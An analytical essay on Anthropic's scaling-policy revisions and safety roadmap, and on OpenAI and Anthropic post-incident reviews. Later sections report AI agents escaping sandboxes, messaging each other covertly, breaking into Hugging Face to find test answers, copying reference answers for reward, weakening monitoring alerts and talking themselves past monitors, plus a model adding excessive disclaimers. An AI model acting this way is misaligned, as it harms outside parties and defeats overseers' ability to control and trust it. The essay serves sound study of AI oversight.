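The forcing function was the only one of the policy's goals that Anthropic could achieve by itself. The consensus it hoped for also depended on the thresholds producing clear evidence, which they didn't.

### The first reviews

Anthropic first reviewed the policy after eight months, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It reported that the policy had helped it set priorities and that around 8% of its employees now worked on security or related areas. It repeated its commitment to pause training or deployment if its safeguards weren't ready, but found parts of the policy ambiguous. It had chosen in advance which test results would count as too dangerous, so that commercial pressure couldn't lead it to relax the standard later.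 It admitted that, as a result, some thresholds might be crude or arbitrary.

The review also described most of the testing problems that Anthropic blamed two years later for the policy's failures. Question-and-answer tests were quick but not very realistic. Trials comparing people using a model with people using a search engine were more informative but slow. Testers couldn't be sure they had drawn out everything a model could do.

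Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry on its policy updates page that it had not always followed its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety buffer the policy required.

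Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for a three-day delay. But it dealt with two of them by relaxing the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect a model. It had sensible reasons for both changes, since frequent deadlines had left less time for better tests and nobody could calculate the buffer reliably. However, Anthropic writes these rules itself, so it can always respond to a missed one by changing it.

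### What Anthropic counts as successes

Anthropic's best evidence that its scaling policy worked as a forcing function is its defense against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says their cost was reasonable.

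Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, gave more detail in a forum post in his own name. He believed Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to jailbreak for these uses without something like the RSP. Making them hard to jailbreak required help from many teams with other priorities, including those responsible for products, customer complaints and partner companies, and the policy gave them a common goal. But he was unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he considered the policy's effect on security mixed.

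Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 standard in the month it activated the safeguards. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers Anthropic had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was a likelier route to mass misuse than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticizes the policy because Anthropic changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

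On the race to the top, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023 and write that many modeled their frameworks on the RSP. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

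This is a real success, though METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, may deserve some of the credit because it developed and promoted the basic idea with Karnofsky in 2023. Companies also copied the form of the policy more readily than its strictness. Google's first framework contained no commitments, and Karnofsky doesn't think any law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

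### Why the thresholds didn't produce agreement

Anthropic found a "zone of ambiguity" where it had expected models to either clearly cross a threshold or clearly not. Its main example is biology. The ASL-3 threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

A model that can't answer written questions about handling dangerous pathogens probably can't guide a beginner through making a weapon. But a model that answers them all correctly may still be of little use in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it also can't show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous,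 especially because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies were finished.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

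Anthropic was uncertain about its model's biological risk, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But this didn't help build consensus, because a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous can't easily persuade rivals or governments to act.

The other failure was government action, which Anthropic says moved slowly as policymakers turned to competitiveness and economic growth. This was a serious problem for the policy because the safeguards for later levels might be impossible without governments' help. For example, a report by the research organization RAND described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated the policy's purpose, so it decided to rewrite the policy instead.

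### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The same sentence opens the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 and removed the sentence.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, but protecting model weights against state attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stopped development, less careful ones would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

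The remaining promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

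Version 3 also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, two weeks after Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. According to Williams and Freund, the new threshold matches Anthropic's previous definition of the next level up. The timing looks bad but has a reasonable explanation, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year and Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

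More worryingly, by Anthropic's own reasoning, as Williams and Freund summarize it, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If so, its earlier findings that models had not crossed a threshold deserve less weight.

### The dispute over the pause

thezvi argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on, though he also thinks it was better to admit this early than to break the promise quietly later. Much of his evidence comes from what employees said about the policy. In one exchange, a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the policy: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

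Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company could not back out of its scaling policy. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account for the promise.

Karnofsky replied that he had never wanted the policy to work through a voluntary pause. He had hoped it would push companies to build safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and help people agree on the risks. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and METR's original proposal allowed exceptions if careful companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Hubinger similarly said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where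 the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He added that the approach had always depended on regulation.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. But another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded much of the criticism, writing that the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, that this reflected poor judgment, and that he was among those at fault. He still thinks version 3 is the better policy and that Hubinger's comment is a poor example because critics took it out of context.

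Thomas also said that staff could read discussion of something like version 3 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy after that, in March and May 2025, and the May version still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy. thezvi reports that the board approved the change only very recently, but for about a year employees, unlike outsiders, had reason to doubt the commitment.

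The critics are right about what readers could reasonably believe. Karnofsky is probably describing his own intentions accurately, but the reasons for making a commitment don't settle what it required. A company can promise to pause in the hope that governments will later make everyone pause, and the promise still stands if they don't.

Anthropic's better defense is the exception it wrote into the policy. The first version's exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government for regulation. Close readers knew that the promise had limits. However, Anthropic wrote in version 3 that no such situation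 had yet arisen, so it changed the rule before the exception applied.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two sides. They first reacted badly to the change but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and be tempted to play down the extra risk from its own models, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last. They were less troubled than other critics because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they agree that the company let people believe the commitment was binding, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

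They also argue that if, as Anthropic says, only collective action can solve the problem, the company should push harder for strong regulation than it had by then. One forum commenter, whom thezvi quotes, went further and argued that Anthropic's leaders had helped create the lack of political will that they now gave as a reason. In October 2026, eight months after the rewrite, Anthropic set itself a goal of developing policy options for slowing AI development, which partly answers this objection.

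### The roadmap's record so far

Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which cover security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It doesn't call these goals hard commitments. The table covers all twelve entries in Anthropic's update log up to 24 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Goal | What Anthropic did | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | "Moonshot" security projects | Chose and began two projects | Completed |
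| 2 April | Data retention | Finished an internal report on improving safeguards | Completed |
| 5 May | Data retention | Decided not to set a follow-up goal | Dropped |
| 5 May | "Moonshot" security projects | Moved one deadline from 15 May to 30 September | Date moved |
| 8 July | Roadmap for policymakers | Counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting the goal | Completed |
| 10 July | Upholding Claude's Constitution | Changed when it must update the public text | Wording changed |
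| 29 July | "Moonshot" security projects | Corrected a mistyped deadline | Correction |
| 19 October | "Moonshot" security projects | Judged both projects broadly achieved | Completed |
| 19 October | General security improvements | Added goals for datacenters and platforms | Expanded |
| 19 October | Internal red-teaming | Beat its public bug bounty with an automated system | Completed early |
| 19 October | Upholding Claude's Constitution | Retired the goal | Dropped |
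| 19 October | Policy | Set two new goals | Added |

Anthropic has completed four of the roadmap's eight original goals and retired one. The other three aren't due until 2027. Completing half in eight months is a good record, but three of the completed goals were to start some projects, write an internal report and publish policy proposals. A company can usually do such things once it decides to, and Anthropic had said in February that it was highly confident about the projects and the report.

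Red-teaming, or attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses, was a harder goal. In Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old versions, the company had only moderate confidence that it could match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. Its automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with eight questions each. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and equaled it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests. Anthropic finished nearly three months early and judged the result by the test it had set in February. It hasn't yet published the details, so outsiders can't check how it compared the attempts.

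The deadline Anthropic moved was for a project exploring how it could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. It wanted to put the people and money into its general security improvements first. This is a sensible trade between two goals on the same list, and the company announced it ten days before the deadline.

In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of that project, but admitted that it had not focused on the physical controls. The shortfall was smaller than "broadly" suggests, because the deadline applied only to a first phase, which consisted of an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary look at costs and timelines. Anthropic reported making the inventory and testing the effect on productivity. In the other project, it built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular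 model, so that attackers can't secretly replace or alter the model.

Anthropic's change to the date in the goal's heading was also a genuine typo correction, and it did not give the company extra time. A June version of the roadmap gave 15 September in the heading but 30 September in the log entry of 5 May.

The change to the wording of the Constitution goal is less trivial. Claude's Constitution describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company had promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal changes, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it revised the text in January and deployed a model trained on it in June, the public would see the revision by April under the old wording, but might not see it until September under the new one. Anthropic called this a clarification, although it allows a longer delay.

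### The retired alignment goal

The Constitution goal, the only roadmap goal labeled as alignment, was due on 1 October 2026. Anthropic retired it 18 days later. The company reported on each of the goal's four main parts.

Anthropic had kept the public Constitution up to date and used interpretability in its alignment assessments. It had also checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. Stopping may be reasonable given the staff time involved, but the check was designed to find only serious conflicts that Claude could detect. A clean result therefore shows little about subtler problems or any that Claude shares.

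The company fell short on the remaining part, red-teaming its own case that its models are safe, which it did less extensively than it had intended. In February, Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the assessments that didn't involve interpretability, which seem to include this one. It had been only moderately confident about the parts that did, but it achieved those.

The archive marks the goal as retired rather than missed. Anthropic said it retired the goal because it wanted time to think about which goals work best for alignment. It had promised to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it couldn't achieve them. The explanation is compatible with that promise, and good alignment goals are hard to set, but it could also be a gentler way to describe a partial miss.

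Anthropic said it would publish more about its thinking, but by 24 November it had added neither the explanation nor a later log entry to the roadmap page. As of that date, alignment was the only one of the four areas without its own dated goal, though a separate goal to monitor all of the company's internal AI development partly overlaps with it. Anthropic still says on the page that it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, a capability it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

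### Can a company discipline itself this way?

Karnofsky argues for the roadmap on the grounds that companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target, if the target is ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old policy failed partly because its later targets were not achievable, so they distorted Anthropic's judgment about risk instead of speeding up its work. He admits it's an open question whether the new goals will motivate Anthropic as strongly as the threat of holding back a model.

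Choosing achievable goals also makes the results harder to interpret. Before setting each goal, staff asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was possible, so a high completion rate would be expected even if the roadmap changed nothing. Better evidence would be work that Anthropic would otherwise have neglected for commercial reasons. The 2025 classifiers are a fairly good example, but they came from the old policy, under which the company had committed to a delay if it didn't have them.

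In a follow-up post, thezvi objected that Anthropic promises only to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. Williams and Freund raise the same concern about the roadmap, comparing it to grading one's own homework. They suggest that Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its goals. This would help with alignment in particular, because counting the people working on a problem is easier than showing that they have solved it.

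Anthropic's grading is subject to some checks. The company must discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, though outside reviewers have to examine the reports only in limited circumstances. All full-time employees can see the unredacted roadmap, so they could object if a public verdict were misleading. Thomas's comments show that at least some are willing to criticize the company in public.

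The log keeps the old wording of each goal, so outsiders can see that the red-teaming goal had a fairly clear test while the alignment goal relied on words such as "thoroughly". The grades are most believable where Anthropic defined success in advance. A replacement alignment goal should also include such a definition, for example the number of planted flaws that audits must find.

The next real test is on 1 January 2027, when Anthropic is due to have centralized records of all its critical AI development and to be using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees and models. Meeting this goal could slow down the company's own researchers, so it would be better evidence of discipline than publishing another report. The policy goal due two weeks later, on the pace of AI development, will be much easier to meet, because Anthropic can either publish a proposal or explain why it decided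 not to.

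## Reviews written after safety failures

Some of the most specific self-criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic comes from reviews written after a model misbehaved. Anthropic could choose the goals on its roadmap, but a company reviewing a failure has to explain a particular event, with dates and decisions that outsiders can ask about.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's short first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage.

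OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

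The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The mistake went back to how OpenAI measured success. Since InstructGPT, it had treated people's preferences as evidence that a model was better aligned. OpenAI had warned of this kind of flattery in its 2022 plan, but more than two years later its launch process still had no test for it. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The company disclosed that it used its tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress than to block launches.

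OpenAI promised that behavior problems would now block a launch, even if metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. This substantially changed the rules for releasing models but left the training method mostly unchanged, and OpenAI still described user ratings as often useful.

### A model that kept trying

The next review, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), concerned a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI had given some employees access to it. The review described failures that the company's tests before deployment had not covered.

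In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer OpenAI was using to keep it off the internet, and then published the results on the public site. Earlier models had given up when they could not get out. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the idea in their own record attempts, and pausing the model could not undo that.

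In another case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI had designed many of its controls to approve or block one action at a time, assuming that harmful plans would contain a harmful step.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
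- It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The outcome was harmless partly because of luck, though OpenAI may have had good reasons to call the incident minor.

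OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model to a few people first and expands access as it finds and fixes problems. On the day it published this conclusion, OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents were still in testing, so a gradual release would not have stopped them.

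### The Hugging Face report

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages through a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the tests. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

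#### The warnings

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The table uses the dates in the technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
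| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software service | Took the service offline and closed the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

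The message board disappeared in early July only as a side effect of repairing the service, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. The June alert is the most damaging entry, because the responders had roughly understood what was happening. The summary on OpenAI's website mentions the May observation but leaves out the June alert, which readers have to find in OpenAI's technical report. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but according to Fortune (2026) OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which includes none of the four dates in the table.

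#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behavior: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another.

The second pattern has the clearest numerical evidence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer from other forms of cheating but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

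Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because it recognized it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the rest.

OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Training had therefore strengthened some of the behavior OpenAI later had to contain.

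The summary's phrase "warning shot" therefore fits the evidence better than the technical report's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's July post had already described a persistent model getting out of a sandbox, and the habits behind the attack were growing during training.

#### What OpenAI changed

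Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. There it relied on a sandbox it had tested and validated, and left out most of the protections on the models its customers use.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior. And people had received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

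The new rules on responding to alerts may therefore matter as much as the monitors. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also now requires monitoring for training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

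OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Much of the safe behavior therefore depended on the setup around the model, which a company can forget to include.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

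In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations.

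Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked its partners to adopt new rules under which testers state exactly which systems are in scope and make sure each challenge can be solved. The last rule addresses the same weakness OpenAI had found in its own tests.

#### Flawed training tasks

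Anthropic was more forthcoming than OpenAI about problems in its training, including some from before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model, Mythos Preview, which had learned to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and add too many disclaimers because a reward for honesty favored both habits. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which researchers at all three companies had warned against.

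By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production mix for problems such as rewards a model could get by cheating. Even after this, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To test whether such tasks could explain serious misbehavior, the company then trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far. The experiment is better evidence about causes than OpenAI's observation that bad behavior rose during training, because Anthropic changed the training and compared the results. But because the experiment used a concentrated set of flawed tasks, it doesn't show how much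 a few of them contribute to misbehavior in an ordinary training run.

#### A corrected verdict

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. In a longer assessment published after the August post, Anthropic withdrew that claim and admitted it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

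The researchers replayed the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system.

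Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. This undermines the alignment assessments the company publishes with each model, and may be part of why it later wanted time to rethink its alignment goals. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their 30% rate is hard to interpret.

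The assessment also conflicts with OpenAI's confidence in monitoring. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Reading a model's reasoning works well when it states what the model is doing, but less well when the model has settled on an innocent explanation.

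Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training. The flawed tasks may therefore be a better explanation for the recklessness than for the self-deception.

Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that had internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, argued that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair judgment of the systems it had at the time, since the January incident went unnoticed until August.

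### Pachocki's essay

OpenAI had already slowed model development before its chief scientist wrote about strategy. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for this, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

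In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do what it has been asked. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts on them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. The July agents illustrate the difference, because they pursued a goal energetically but showed little of this judgment.

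Besides rewarding good behavior during reinforcement learning, developers can build on what a model learned in pretraining, for instance by strengthening the well-behaved characters it has learned to imitate. Pachocki sees a weakness in this approach too, because enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model that generally thinks in an aligned way to bend its reasoning to reach them. He thought recent incidents involving another company's model were probably an example, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.

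Since both methods can fail in new situations, he considers the ability to check alignment arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves. That ability is weakening, mostly because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which he wants governments or outside auditors to enforce.

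This is a considerable change from the 2022 plan, which discussed the limits of OpenAI's methods but did not make the pace of development depend on them. The research direction has changed much less. Pachocki's top priority is still to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He argues that alignment has usually advanced together with general AI progress, as with RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, and that defending against other people's AI will require powerful models.

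Both arguments have some force, but they could also justify continuing at almost any level of risk. Pachocki partly anticipates this objection, warning that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also says that speeding up AI research may not be the right choice for the field as a whole, but OpenAI is doing it because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. The company published the essay with its announcement about the research intern, in which, Fortune noted, it reported a record number of experiments per researcher in mid-August.

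### From one layer to several

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models can develop unexpected behavior at each new level of ability, which makes safety cases harder to write for them than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

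Many of the guidelines correspond to something that went wrong in the summer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include:

- reviewing training tasks with both AI agents and people, and penalizing models that exploit them
- tracking whether models recognize tests, with thresholds that block further training
- hiding a model's reasoning from the graders that reward it
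- storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them
- pausing a run automatically when a serious alert goes off

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into rules. A company that writes its own safety case also decides whether the case is convincing. Critics raised the same problem about Anthropic's scaling policy.

Later evidence shows that monitoring improved faster than containment. In September, two months after OpenAI began tightening its sandboxes, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new system, which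 raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what the system had to find.

OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents had weakened monitoring alerts. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on monitoring, because the agents can interfere with the system meant to catch them.

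OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection and how the company's reliance on them shifts. During training, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxes and monitors because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once people are using the model. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of a change in priorities than a new procedure would be, because the company gave up a product.

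Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but monitoring and alignment are not fully independent. The biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue its attack would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and a model with a goal of avoiding a monitor is already misaligned.

### Strategy or safeguards?

Most of the changes concern safeguards and the quality of training. After the flattering update, OpenAI kept training on user ratings and added tests. After the Hugging Face incident, it said that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, and set out to teach models when to stop. Anthropic fixed its training tasks and added more alignment training. Neither company proposed to stop training agents to pursue hard goals for long periods, although that training is a likely cause of the problems.

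There is a reasonable case for this. Persistence is much of what makes the agents useful, and if one company gave it up, its competitors probably wouldn't. Biased reasoning has also become less common in Anthropic's newer models, which is some evidence that better training helps. The argument against is that similar failures kept appearing in different forms. One model got out of its sandbox to publish a result, a group of agents got out to find test answers, and another model found a way onto the internet after OpenAI had strengthened its defenses. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

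The reviews come closer to questioning strategy when they discuss speed. Requiring evidence of safety before a training run can continue makes capability progress depend on alignment progress, at least on paper. An OpenAI essay of 30 November went further by proposing limits on capability. Such limits would be a larger change than any new monitor or sandbox, because they would restrict what the company is trying to build.

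The bet on automated alignment research has received much less scrutiny. The July agents worked for long periods with little supervision, shared their findings and tried to raise a score. Anthropic's automated researchers worked in much the same way, and some of those cheated too, though on a much smaller scale. Leike originally argued that people could discard whatever research they couldn't evaluate, but that doesn't help if the agents do damage while producing it. Pachocki uses the July attack to show that alignment training is brittle, but he doesn't discuss what it implies for an AI researcher that OpenAI hopes will help solve alignment.

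## Personal posts compared with company documents

Pachocki's essay was a personal statement on a company website. Other staff write on forums, in their own newsletters or on X. Former staff sometimes dispute what a company has written about its past. When a personal post and a company document cover the same subject, readers can compare them to see what each leaves out.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-2

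One such dispute concerns OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, a company can only practice for the jump by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI said it had done with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it.

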